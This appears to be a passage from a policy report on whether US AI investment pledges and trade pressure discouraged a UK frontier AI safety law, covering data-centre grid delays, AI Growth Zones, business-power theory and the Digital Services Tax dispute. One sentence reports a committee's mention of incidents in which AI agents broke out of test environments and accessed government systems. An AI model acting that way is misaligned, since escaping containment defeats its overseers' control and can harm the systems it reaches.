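When it announced its pledge, Microsoft had also said that the investment was possible partly because the government was reforming planning, increasing electricity capacity and creating "a more stable and open regulatory environment". It asked for clarity and predictability but did not mention a frontier AI law. Such a law might provide both, as ministers had argued in January 2025, or a company might see it as a new burden.

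In July 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) reported the Guardian's finding that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before the announcement. The article also mentioned an earlier investigation in which the newspaper found a scaffolding yard where a supercomputer was supposed to be. That yard was at Loughton, the site for Microsoft's supercomputer, which Nscale listed as a separate project from Stargate UK.

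The fact that OpenAI did not visit the site fits its cautious wording in September 2025. The company had made no firm commitment to rent the GPUs, so it could pause without breaking a promise. The lack of a visit does not prove that OpenAI never meant to use the site, particularly if another company is responsible for building there.

### The Loughton supercomputer and the electricity grid

For Microsoft's supercomputer, Nscale was to build a 50-megawatt data centre in Loughton, north-east of London, and install 23,040 Nvidia GPUs there in early 2027. Microsoft would rent the computing power. The site could later expand to 90 megawatts, enough to power about 315,000 typical homes, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026).

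Nscale had expected its Loughton site to have electricity by the end of 2026, but learned that it would not be connected until the 2030s. Microsoft left the project in October, according to *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026). Ingham wrote that Microsoft had declined to comment, but an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026), said Microsoft had confirmed its withdrawal.

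EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026) noted that Reuters gave no reason for the decision and that Microsoft was the site's only publicly announced customer. The grid delay is the obvious explanation for the withdrawal, since chips are useless without power and lose value quickly as better ones appear.

Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue" and said that it would still build at Loughton and was looking for other sources of power. It also said that its relationship with Microsoft remained strong. Microsoft appears to have left the Loughton site, but the two companies are still working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States, under agreements that Nscale values at $44 billion up to 2033.

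Nscale's finances may make the delay harder to manage. It lost $1 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $140.6 million, according to documents for its planned New York stock market listing. Fast-growing data centre companies often lose money at first because they pay for buildings and chips long before customers pay them. But they need customers with firm contracts, and Nscale had lost the only customer it had named for Loughton.

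Stargate UK and Loughton together were supposed to house up to about 54,000 of the 60,000 GPUs that Nscale planned to install in Britain. Unless Nscale finds other sites or customers for them, Nvidia looks unable to meet its target of 120,000 GPUs in Britain by the end of 2026.

Loughton's problem is common. A data centre needs a contract with an electricity network, which may have to build new lines or substations before it can supply the site. The energy regulator, Ofgem, reported that contracts to draw power from the grid grew from a total of 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025. Data centres accounted for at least 80 gigawatts of this.

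Britain has about 2 gigawatts of data centre capacity, and the government estimates that the country will need about 6 gigawatts by 2030. Developers have reserved many times more power than Britain is likely to need. Some are speculators who hope to sell a site with a grid connection, and some may apply in several places but build in only one. Their applications can delay projects that are ready to start.

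In July 2026 Ofgem proposed charging large data centre developers between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection. They would get the money back when the site received power, but lose it if they left the queue early. For a site of Loughton's initial size, the fee would be between £12 million and £36 million, which might deter speculators but which a serious developer could probably afford.

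These obstacles have little to do with frontier AI regulation, and repealing a safety law or promising never to pass one would not have given Loughton a connection in 2026.

### Progress in the AI Growth Zones

The AI Growth Zones were supposed to solve some of these problems. The government had chosen five by early 2026: Culham, North East England, Lanarkshire in Scotland, and two in Wales. Each is meant to support more than 500 megawatts of data centres. The government had already promised the zones faster planning and power connections, and in a November 2025 policy paper it added help with electricity prices.

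POST's *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?*, a research note for Parliament, gives the government's figures of £28.2 billion in planned investment and 15,000 expected jobs across the zones. These figures do not measure what companies have spent there.

A freedom of information request has since shown how uncertain such figures can be. The government had announced that the North East zone could attract up to £20 billion, but no investor had committed the money. According to *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), officials later explained that the figure was their estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, in effect the cost of building enough data centres to use it.

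EuropeanPowell, who advised the campaign group that made the request, also argues that the zone added nothing new. Ten large data centres in the area had received planning permission in March 2025, six months before the government created the zone, and developers planned no others. This criticism is slightly overstated if zone status later gives the project cheaper or earlier electricity. But the government had no grounds for crediting the zone with data centres that developers were already planning.

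Lanarkshire has made more definite progress. In August 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) announced new investment and a Scottish base for the American computer company Dell. The government said the zone would support more than 3,400 jobs. "Support" is broader than "create" and can include temporary work and jobs at suppliers. The investment is also a new pledge, which companies still have to turn into buildings and equipment.

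Ministers have found it easier to make progress on planning, because they control much of the process. They told English councils to give substantial weight to the national need for data centres. Developers of large projects can also ask a minister, instead of the local council, to decide their applications. Neither change adds to the electricity supply, and both can annoy residents who feel the government has taken the decision away from them.

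By the autumn of 2026, people living near proposed data centres were increasingly opposing them, as Carbonez (2026) described in *Britain's Data Center Boom Meets Growing Resistance*. The same month, Clark and colleagues listed heavy use of electricity and water among the main policy problems. Data centres consume about 2.5% of Britain's electricity, and their use could quadruple by 2030.

Spotlight on Corruption, the campaign group that obtained the North East figures, argues that the public had too little influence from the beginning. *Zoned Out*, its paper on the zones, criticises the government for pressing ahead without a national public consultation while businesses dominated access to ministers. EuropeanPowell reports that businesses made up 79.3% of the organisations at ministers' meetings about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Ministers naturally meet the companies that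 build data centres when they discuss building them, so the percentage alone does not show improper influence. But it does suggest that ministers heard much more about investors' needs than about the fears of people living nearby.

Burnham's government responded in October 2026 with a Data Centre Covenant, which sets voluntary standards on matters such as environmental protection and training for local workers. Developers that meet the standards can get help connecting to the grid faster if the government considers their projects strategic. The most important projects can also generate their own electricity, for instance with gas turbines, while they wait for a connection. That could help a delayed site such as Loughton, but burning gas would make it harder for ministers to meet their climate targets and might anger more residents.

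The new government did not want to slow construction. In November, its growth minister said that data centres would continue as "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*). Most of the benefits ministers had promised had not yet arrived, and companies could still withdraw, so an unbuilt project may influence policy more than a finished one.

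## How reliance on investment could make an AI law costlier

Starmer's ministers could speed up planning permission for a data centre, but they could not order Microsoft or OpenAI to build one. Political scientists have argued since the 1970s that governments' dependence on private investment gives companies influence over them, even when the companies ask for nothing. If so, American firms could have made a frontier AI bill less attractive to ministers without mentioning it.

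### Structural power

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom made the best-known version of the argument in *Politics and Markets* (1977). Company managers decide where to invest and how many people to employ, yet voters blame the government when jobs disappear. A government in a market economy cannot order companies to invest, so it offers them incentives such as tax breaks, infrastructure and favourable laws. Hans Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* quotes Lindblom's remark that an official who understands this "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured" into giving business a privileged position.

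Political scientists call this influence the structural power of business. Firms also have instrumental power, which comes from lobbying, political donations and friends in office. Structural power is much harder to observe. A minister might delay a bill for fear of the headlines if a company then cancelled a data centre, and the company might never find out.

Lindblom compared the market to a prison, in which falling investment quickly punishes governments for policies that reduce profits. Critics pointed out that democracies have very different laws, including many that business opposed. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, reply that structural power, which business has because governments depend on its investment, varies. A firm has more of this power when ministers believe it can easily go elsewhere. Ministers have reason to worry only about rules they expect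 to reduce profits, and the pressure is weaker when a rule would hurt some companies and help others. Fear of losing investment can also keep a proposal off the agenda, but companies have to lobby to influence the details of a law because ministers cannot infer them from that fear alone.

Hacker and Pierson's main example is American social policy before the 1930s. State governments feared that costly laws would drive employers into neighbouring states, and by 1929 only six states had passed old-age pension laws, all of them weak. But laws to compensate injured workers spread rapidly in the same period because most employers wanted them. Accident lawsuits were expensive and unpredictable, and 95% of employers in a 1910 survey favoured automatic compensation.

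British ministers made a similar case for the frontier AI bill in January 2025, saying it would give companies certainty. If developers agreed, the bill would resemble accident compensation, and structural power would hardly affect it. If developers expected delays and fines, the bill would be more like the pensions.

Companies can also use structural power deliberately, as Culpepper and Reinke's *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts* shows with the example of the 2008 financial crisis. The British government wanted all the large banks to join a common plan to raise capital. HSBC could refuse because it was healthy and earned most of its revenue abroad. Healthy American banks depended on the American market, where regulators could make business difficult for them for years, so they accepted their government's terms.

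OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are closer to HSBC's position, since Britain provides only a small part of their business. They can easily put their next data centre in Norway or Texas. Carrying out a threat to leave the British market altogether would cost them more, because they would lose their AI sales to British hospitals and banks.

Two writers have applied this kind of reasoning to the Technology Prosperity Deal. Kirkwood argues that Starmer's government largely pinned its hopes for AI-led growth on American money, and notes accusations that it put regulation at risk to look pro-business. Fattahi (2025), in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, describes a tension between attracting American investment and staying free to regulate. In Fattahi's view, Britain needed the deal to show that it was still attractive after Brexit, while the United States saw Britain as one partner among many. Both describe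 a real imbalance, but neither shows that a minister held back the frontier AI bill because of it.

### Regulatory chill

"Regulatory chill" occurs when a government delays, weakens or drops a rule because it fears how investors will respond. Most research on the subject concerns treaties that let foreign investors seek compensation from governments through arbitration. The Technology Prosperity Deal gives American companies no such right. Ministers considering a frontier AI bill would fear cancelled projects or tariffs rather than a damages award, but they might respond in much the same way.

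A threat against one government can lead others to give way. *Regulatory chill in a warming world* (2017) describes how tobacco companies used legal claims against one country to delay similar rules in others, and predicts that fossil fuel companies will do the same. Fattahi similarly argues that the suspension of the British deal showed France, Italy and Spain that taxing American technology firms could be expensive.

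Researchers disagree about how common regulatory chill is. *The Impact of Foreign Investors' Challenges to Domestic Regulations* examined share prices after investors challenged rules that affected a whole industry. Prices rose across the industry, even for domestic firms that could not easily bring such claims. This suggests that shareholders expected governments to retreat from costly rules, but it does not show that governments did. Côté's *Is It Chilly Out There?* found only weak empirical support for regulatory chill.

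The disagreement is hard to settle because governments have little reason to admit that they changed a policy to please foreign investors. For *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals*, published by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, researchers interviewed 51 Canadian policy insiders about how ministries checked proposals before anyone outside saw them. Tienhaara (2010), in *Regulatory Chill and the Threat of Arbitration*, argues that the subject needs the methods of political science and that lawyers have often dismissed it too early. Lawyers can study statutes and arbitration rulings, but they may find no written record of a bill that ministers quietly dropped.

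### The obsolescing bargain

Investors may lose influence once they have spent their money. The economist Raymond Vernon set out this theory, the "obsolescing bargain", in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Governments compete to offer a company good terms while it can still choose between countries. Once it has dug a mine or built a factory, it cannot take the asset away, so the government can raise taxes, add conditions or even seize the property, making the original bargain obsolete. The theory seemed to explain why many developing countries nationalised foreign mines and oilfields in the 1970s.

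A data centre has some of the same weakness, because its owner cannot move the building, the land or the grid connection. A British government might therefore wait until American companies had built their data centres before passing its AI law. On this theory, ministers who depended on investment would be more likely to postpone the frontier AI bill than to abandon it.

But *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reports that such bargains seldom became obsolete in practice, particularly in high-technology manufacturing. Companies kept their influence by continuing to offer new investment. In Mexico, foreign carmakers became more powerful after they arrived, because local suppliers came to depend on them and the government wanted their next technology.

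AI data centres probably resemble Mexican car factories more than mines. Their most expensive contents are chips, which lose value quickly and which the owner can remove or decline to replace. A government that wants the next generation of chips therefore has to keep the owner willing to invest.

Eden and colleagues also describe how foreign oil companies defeated Canada's National Energy Program by moving rigs out of the country and cancelling new investments, and by persuading the US government to support them.

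By December 2026, American companies had yet to build much of what they had pledged in Britain, so on Vernon's theory their influence should have been near its height. But some projects had failed for reasons other than AI regulation, which complicates this. Once Microsoft had withdrawn from Loughton, it could no longer threaten to do so, and ministers had one less project to protect.

### When ministers would legislate

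These theories can be combined in a simple rule. Ministers introduce a bill when:

B > C + (p × V) + (q × R)

- **B** is the benefit they expect, both from preventing harm and from winning votes.
- **C** is the cost of passing the law, including parliamentary time, officials' work and arguments over amendments.
- **p** is the extra chance of losing investment because of the law. A project that would fail anyway for lack of electricity does not count.
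- **V** is the political value of that investment. It includes jobs and growth, but also the embarrassment of losing a project that ministers had celebrated.
- **q** is the extra chance that a foreign government retaliates because of the law.
- **R** is the cost of the retaliation, such as new tariffs or the loss of scientific co-operation.

All six are ministers' own estimates, which may be wrong. The figures below, in points of political value, are invented to show how the rule works.

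| | Before the deal | Investment matters more | Investment matters more and ministers fear losing it | Retaliation is more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit (B) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Legislative cost (C) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Investment (p × V) | 10% × 10 = 1 | 10% × 20 = 2 | 20% × 20 = 4 | 10% × 10 = 1 |
| Retaliation (q × R) | 10% × 20 = 2 | 10% × 20 = 2 | 10% × 20 = 2 | 25% × 20 = 5 |
| Total cost | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
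| Do ministers legislate? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In this example, doubling the political value of the investment does not stop the bill unless ministers also believe that the law would put the investment at risk. With V at 20, they drop the bill once they think the chance of losing the investment is above 15%. A greater risk of retaliation stops the bill even if investment matters no more than before. If a serious AI incident raised the law's benefit to 12, ministers would legislate in all four cases.

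The deal could most easily have raised V, because ministers had presented the pledges as a success and would have been embarrassed to lose them. It probably affected p less. It gave companies more projects to cancel, but they had always been free to build elsewhere, and Britain was already seeking their investment in January 2025.

The deal could also have raised q and R. The condition in Section III gave Washington an easy way to respond to a law it disliked, and suspending the deal meant Britain lost some scientific co-operation. The benefit of a law might have fallen slightly if ministers thought joint work between AISI and its American counterpart would give them much of what they wanted from compulsory testing. The legislative cost would hardly have changed.

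V also depends on whether voters want data centres. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, counted 603 moratoria and other restrictions that American local governments had adopted by October 2026, 534 of them that year. In November, voters rejected all 42 data centre proposals on ballots nationwide. Miklian argues that a company's threat to build elsewhere is weaker when residents expect few jobs and a lot of noise. Growing opposition in Britain could weaken the threat there too, though a minister who has announced billions of pounds of investment may still care more about losing it than nearby residents do.

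The rule leaves out the option of waiting. Waiting is attractive because it does ministers little harm until something goes wrong, and they can keep promising the law while asking companies to invest. But investors then have to guess what the law will contain, and this may discourage them more than the law itself would.

### Would a frontier AI law drive data centres away?

Many of the companies that build, equip or own data centres do not develop frontier models. A narrow law of the kind Labour promised would affect them only through their customers.

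| Company | Would the law cover it? | How could its British investment suffer? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Almost certainly | Directly, although it promised no particular sum |
| Google | Almost certainly, through Google DeepMind | Directly, although its new data centre is already open |
| Microsoft | Perhaps, depending on how capable its own models are | Directly if covered; otherwise through developers that use its data centres |
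| Nvidia | Probably not, since its main business is chips | If data centre companies bought fewer chips |
| CoreWeave and Nscale | No, since they rent out computing power | If AI developers rented less |
| Blackstone and other property investors | No | If their tenants left or never came |

The risk may be larger than a count of companies suggests, because Microsoft and Google together pledged about £27 billion of the £31 billion, or 87%. If the law did not cover Microsoft, covered companies' share of the total would fall to about 16%, nearly all of it from Google. A minister worried about investment would therefore want to know whether the law covered Microsoft, and could change that by moving the threshold for a "frontier" model.

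Even a company that the law covered would have little reason to move a data centre because of it. Labour's proposals concerned how developers test their models and what they tell the government. If the duties applied to any company offering a powerful model in Britain, they would be the same whether the model ran in Essex or in Norway. The cost of testing, unlike the cost of electricity, would not grow with the size of the data centre.

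If a law applied only to models *trained* in Britain, however, developers could avoid it by training abroad. Such a law would also do little for safety, since companies already train nearly all frontier models abroad.

Developers might still cancel a data centre to punish Britain for the law, even though moving it would save them nothing under the law. They could intend this as a warning if they feared that other countries would copy the law or that a later government would extend it. Culpepper and Reinke would call this a deliberate use of structural power. But the company would have to give up a site it otherwise wanted, so the threat would be more credible if the company already had doubts about the site.

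### France and California

France has attracted much larger pledges than Britain while being subject to a much broader AI law. The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, reports that companies pledged more than €110 billion for AI and data centres at the 2026 Choose France summit, where the French government courts foreign investors. Stanciuc (2026), in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*, gives a lower total of €93 billion for the summit. On either figure, a single plan by the Japanese investor SoftBank, worth up to €75 billion, accounted for most of the total.

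Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026) reported that a further round of announcements in November included several data centre, cloud and AI projects. The AI Act did not make it impossible to invest in France.

France also had cheap nuclear electricity, which Britain lacked. Stan (2026), in *France’s energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it*, identifies this as the country's advantage, and President Emmanuel Macron advertised France's reliable nuclear power and available land. Cheap power could outweigh a considerable regulatory burden. France might have attracted even more investment without the AI Act, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

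The French investors were not typical frontier developers either. SoftBank mainly provides capital. TerraDaily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears* lists the backers of a €50 billion campus near Paris as the Emirati fund MGX, France's state investment bank, Nvidia and the AI company Mistral. Of these, only Mistral is primarily a model developer, and it is based in France. The French pledges are therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI or Google would react to a British law.

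The French projects are also still pledges, and some may run into problems like those at Loughton. Chang reports warnings that grid constraints and slow approvals could delay them, and some residents near the Paris campus oppose it.

California is a better comparison for the content of the law. Its governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, eleven days after Britain signed the Technology Prosperity Deal. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. This is close to the narrow, transparency-based law that many people expected from Labour.

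OpenAI, Anthropic and Google remained based in California, and investors kept putting money into them. But these companies already had thousands of employees there and access to the state's engineers and venture capital. Moving a headquarters is much harder than choosing another country for a new data centre. California's experience therefore shows that a frontier AI law need not drive out established developers, but it does not show whether such a law would affect a country trying to attract them.

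Developers build many of their largest data centres outside California, where land and power are cheaper. OpenAI is still subject to California's law when it puts its computers in Texas. This supports the view that the location of a data centre is largely separate from the regulation of its owner's models.

Ministers can learn little about foreign retaliation from either case. Washington can sue California or withhold federal money, but it cannot impose tariffs on the state. France negotiates trade through the European Union, whose market of about 450 million people gives it more bargaining power than Britain has alone. A British minister could accept that SB 53 and the AI Act had not harmed investment and still fear Washington's reaction to a similar British law.

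A more convincing test would compare investment, before and after a new law passed, by companies it covered and by similar companies in the same country that it did not. If the law deterred investment, spending by OpenAI and Google should fall relative to spending by companies such as CoreWeave. The comparison would still need adjusting, because CoreWeave rents computing power to frontier developers.

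### Mistaken fears and the value of trust

The evidence that a frontier AI law would drive away data centres is weak, but ministers may not know that or may not want to take the risk. Structural power depends on what ministers believe, so one who wrongly thinks there is a one-in-five chance of losing a major project will act just as cautiously as one who is right. Officials in American states similarly worried about losing employers, often without any company threatening them.

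Companies do not have to say anything for this to work. Woll (2016) compared bank rescues in several countries and concluded that the financial industry had the most structural power when it collectively did nothing and left governments to solve the problem. The fact that no developer publicly threatened to leave Britain over the bill is therefore weak evidence that ministers felt no pressure.

Delay alone does not show that ministers feared losing investment. Internal advice, meeting notes or officials' recollections could show whether they came to fear this after January 2025.

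Supporters of regulation also have an economic argument. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, argued that Britain would get the full benefit of AI only if people trusted it. It said recent incidents had damaged that trust, including some in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. The committee wanted new safeguards, some of them in law, and thought Britain could export its expertise in checking AI systems.

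The committee estimated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It started from estimates by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of labour productivity. The £400 billion figure uses the top of that range. At the bottom, the same calculation gives about £120 billion. (The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* also contains a figure of £400 billion, but that is a separate estimate for 2030.)

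Each sum is the possible gain from AI as a whole, and safeguards can be credited only with the part that Britain would lose without them. If, for illustration, distrust would cost the country a tenth of the gain from AI and good safeguards would prevent half of that loss, the safeguards would be worth up to £20 billion a year after ten years, before subtracting their own costs. The committee did not estimate either proportion.

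Trust would also encourage the use of AI more than the construction of data centres, so ministers could accept everything the committee said about growth and still worry about losing a data centre in Northumberland. But the potential gain from wider use is so much larger than the pledged investment that even a small increase in trust could be worth more than several lost projects.

These benefits are hard to argue for politically because they arrive slowly and are spread across the economy, while the press reports a cancelled data centre the same day, with the company's name and the sum involved.

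### How to tell the explanations apart

Ministers might have delayed the frontier AI bill because they feared losing investment or provoking Washington, or because of domestic problems such as a dispute over copyright, a crowded parliamentary timetable or uncertainty about what to put in the bill. Each of these causes would leave somewhat different evidence.

| Evidence | Fear of losing investment | Fear of Washington | Domestic problems |
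|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Delays follow major pledges or warnings from companies | Delays follow American threats or trade talks | Delays follow reshuffles, policy disputes or a full timetable |
| Reasons given | Officials discuss investors' reactions in private | Officials discuss tariffs or the deal in private | Private and public explanations largely agree |
| Company demands | Developers ask for delay, or ministers expect them to object | American officials object, whatever companies want | Developers are neutral or even want a law |
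| Kinds of rule | Ministers weaken rules that investors dislike and keep others | Ministers weaken rules that Washington dislikes | Difficult bills stall, whoever they affect |

The deal of September 2025 cannot have caused a delay that began that spring, although earlier pledges or the hope of new ones might have. Beyond that, timing alone proves little, because ministers were seeking investment, negotiating with Washington and arguing about copyright during much of the same period.

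The reasons ministers give are useful but incomplete evidence, because a minister worried about investors would be unlikely to say so publicly. Private documents would be stronger evidence. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said at Labour's 2026 party conference that there was no bill on superintelligence partly because Britain lacked the infrastructure to build such a system. He also cited copyright law. If the lack of infrastructure was the real reason, it should become less persuasive as companies build more data centres.

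Companies' requests need similarly careful interpretation. Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November 2026 that he had spoken directly to leading AI developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in that world thought intervention was needed, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). This is evidence that not every developer opposes rules. But Burnham was talking about global guardrails, and a company might support those while resisting a separate British law. Hacker and Pierson warn that businesses sometimes support a policy only because they expect something worse.

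The most informative evidence may come from comparing what happens to different kinds of rule. Hacker and Pierson used this method in their study of American states, where laws that cost employers little tended to pass while expensive ones failed or became much weaker. A British comparison would include the frontier AI bill, the Digital Services Tax, online safety and copyright. If ministers stood firm on other rules that American technology companies disliked and delayed only the frontier AI bill, a general fear of losing investment would be a poor explanation. Pressure from Washington would be a better explanation if ministers gave way mainly on measures that the US government had attacked.

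## How Washington used the deal as a bargaining tool

The United States suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal in December 2025, and talks restarted in February 2026. Ten months later the two governments had still not settled the disputes behind the suspension. American officials objected to Britain's Digital Services Tax, its online safety rules, and its standards for food and industrial goods. They are not known to have asked Britain to drop the frontier AI bill. But in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new frontier models from Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them.

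### The American position before the deal

From its first weeks in office, the Trump administration objected to foreign regulation of American technology companies. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He also said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. His examples were EU laws on online content and data protection, not rules on testing frontier models.

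Later that month Trump issued a memorandum on foreign taxes and regulations. As Kirkwood explains, he used it to warn other countries that the United States would investigate measures it thought discriminated against American companies, and would respond with tariffs. The warning was broad enough to cover a frontier AI law that applied mainly to American developers.

In the Centre for European Reform's *What would a UK-US economic deal really look like?*, the British analyst John Springford suggested a narrow technology deal in which Britain might promise to regulate AI in a similar way to the United States. He thought this could be better than negotiating a full free trade agreement. The memorandum Britain signed in September 2025 contains only a vaguer commitment to "pro-innovation" policy.

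Britain was keen to get the deal. In early July 2025 its ambassador in Washington, Peter Mandelson, promoted a technology partnership by arguing that Britain, unlike the EU, could regulate the industry in a "friendly way", according to Bloomberg Government's *UK-US Tech Union Benefits From Brexit, British Ambassador Says* (2025). He added that Britain would still regulate responsibly and took online harms and child protection seriously.

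On 21 July Mandelson wrote to Starmer about Trump's coming visit to Scotland. According to *Peter Mandelson advised UK PM to pile praise on Trump, emails show* (Cole, 2026), he advised the prime minister to praise Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill" and to lobby him to sign the technology deal during the state visit. The letter, which the British government released in November 2026, shows that Britain was seeking the agreement, so American officials had reason to think that withholding it would hurt Britain.

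In the White House's announcement of the signing, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States was "advancing pro-innovation policies worldwide". Washington was therefore interested in Britain's rules from the start, although Kratsios did not name any of them.

### When and why the US suspended the deal

The US must have suspended the deal by 13 December 2025, when The New York Times' *U.S.-U.K. Trade Deal Hits Stumbling Block* (2025) broke the story. PYMNTS (2025), summarising the newspaper's reporting, wrote that the US had informed Britain "earlier this month". An AFP story in African Insider (2025) says that the White House suspended the deal on Tuesday 16 December. British officials confirmed the pause that day, according to a Reuters story, ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025), so AFP probably gave the date of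 the confirmation.

Kyle, by then business and trade secretary, held trade talks in Washington the week before British officials confirmed the pause. The pause may already have been in force while he was there.

Most of what is known about the American complaints comes from unnamed officials. The New York Times, as Reuters summarised it, reported frustration with Britain's online safety rules, Digital Services Tax and food safety restrictions. The Financial Times, as AFP summarised it, emphasised "non-tariff barriers", rules that make importing harder without taxing it, including British regulations on food and industrial goods. Washington had long wanted Britain to recognise American standards for food and farm products. The two accounts are compatible, but only the first gives prominence to the tax and online safety rules.

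Kratsios explained the suspension publicly, under his own name. TechInformed reported that he hoped to resume work with Britain once it had made "substantial progress" on its commitments under the Economic Prosperity Deal. His explanation closely follows the condition in Section III of the memorandum, so he could justify the suspension without saying publicly that the United States wanted Britain to change its tax or its online safety law.

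Digital policy was already part of the trade talks. In October, ministers told Parliament that the summer's discussions had covered "digital and technology" (UK Parliament, *UK-US Trade*, 2025). In a further statement on 1 December, also published by UK Parliament, they listed "digital and services" among the subjects of November's talks. Neither phrase shows whether the negotiators discussed frontier AI.

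The December statement also shows why Britain could not easily withdraw. The US charged a 25% tariff on British steel, a rate it gave no other country, and a special 10% rate on British cars. Losing these terms would hurt industries unrelated to AI.

Starmer's government played down the suspension. A spokesperson said Britain looked forward to "resuming work on this partnership as quickly as possible", according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). Starmer's own spokesperson declined to discuss details of "live negotiations". Ministers insisted they would not negotiate away Britain's digital regulations or tax. They also said they had allowed more American beef into Britain in May without compromising food standards.

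Some newspapers made the suspension sound larger than it was. *US puts £31bn tech ‘prosperity deal’ with Britain on ice* (2025), a Guardian story carried by Sylhet Mirror, said the US had paused its promised investment. The investment pledges were separate from the memorandum, but a minister who upset Washington could still expect headlines about losing £31 billion.

### The talks restart

According to Kirkwood, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that talks on the deal had restarted. The governments still disagreed about the Digital Services Tax and online safety. Neither government is known to have made a concession in return for the restart.

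British ministers continued to present the deal as a success, although Washington had suspended it. Martuscelli (2026), in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*, reported that Kyle told a conference in Brussels in June that the deal had led to £300 billion of transatlantic commercial activity, and proposed a similar agreement with the EU. Kyle also praised the speed of the negotiations, which had taken three months. His £300 billion figure is nearly ten times the £31 billion of technology pledges, so it must cover much more than AI investment in Britain.

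### The Digital Services Tax and the 100% tariff threat

The dispute over the tax is older than the deal. As Kirkwood recounts, the first Trump administration threatened tariffs in 2020, arguing that the tax discriminated against companies such as Google and Amazon. Starmer's government later came close to cutting the tax in exchange for lower American tariffs, but kept it.

In 2026 the United States threatened 100% tariffs over digital taxes. In August it warned Britain that this was "not a bluff" (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). At that rate, an American importer would pay a £30,000 tariff on a British car worth £30,000, compared with £3,000 at the special 10% rate.

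Kirkwood describes the threat as aimed at countries "introducing" digital taxes, which, read strictly, might exclude Britain, whose tax had existed for six years. But American officials were using the threat to pressure Britain, and a British minister could hardly rely on the wording to protect exporters.

Burnham's government said it was willing to discuss the tax, but accounts differ on how much it was conceding. Ventura presented this as a willingness to reconsider the tax. According to Kirkwood's summary, Politico reported that Britain would replace the tax only once "a global solution" existed.

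If Politico was right, Britain conceded very little. The tax was always meant to last only until countries agreed on international rules for taxing large technology companies. Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026) blames the US government for derailing those negotiations at the OECD. A promise to end the tax after a global agreement requires nothing of Britain while there is no prospect of one. Still, ministers had said in December 2025 that the tax was not negotiable, so agreeing to discuss it was at least a change of tone.

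In a letter to Burnham and his chancellor on 21 September 2026, reproduced by Tax Justice UK, campaign groups said they expected the tax to raise more than £5 billion over the parliament, or about £1 billion a year if the parliament lasts the full five years. They compared this with the cost of Burnham's £2 cap on bus fares and his VAT cut on electricity bills. If the government gave up the tax to protect exporters, it would have to replace the revenue or spend less.

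The campaigners also wanted Burnham to extend the tax to AI companies. If he agreed, OpenAI and Anthropic could become part of a dispute that had mostly concerned search engines, social media and online shops. The two companies might then have a financial reason to ask Washington for help, even if they had no objection to safety rules.

### What diplomats said about Burnham

Burnham worried some people in the technology industry before he became prime minister. He had suggested that he would enforce regulation more strongly and abandon Starmer's "tech boosterism", according to Kirkwood.

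In September, PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reported that, days before Burnham took office on 20 July, British diplomats had tried to reassure Trump officials that he "wouldn't target US tech firms". The quoted words are PoliticsHome's summary, not the diplomats' own.

The reassurance shows that British officials thought a reputation for being tough on technology companies could harm relations with the United States. It is weaker evidence about the frontier AI bill. A promise not to target American companies could mean that Burnham would pass no law falling mainly on them, which would rule out the bill, or only that he would not single them out by nationality, which would allow a law covering every developer above a certain level of capability. The diplomats were also speaking for someone who was not yet prime minister and might not have approved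 the message.

American complaints continued. On 14 September US diplomats called British officials to a private meeting at the American embassy in London and criticised the Online Safety Act, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Reprimanded Over Social Media Laws By US Diplomats* (2026). They also objected to plans to ban under-16s from social media and to make public broadcasters more prominent online.

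### Burnham's meeting with Trump

Burnham met Trump for the first time as prime minister on 22 September, at the United Nations in New York, and arrived with a new agreement on military AI. *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal* (Koopman, 2026) reported before the meeting that Britain's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce would work with its American counterpart to put AI and autonomous systems into use faster. The governments could evidently agree on new AI co-operation while the Technology Prosperity Deal was in difficulty.

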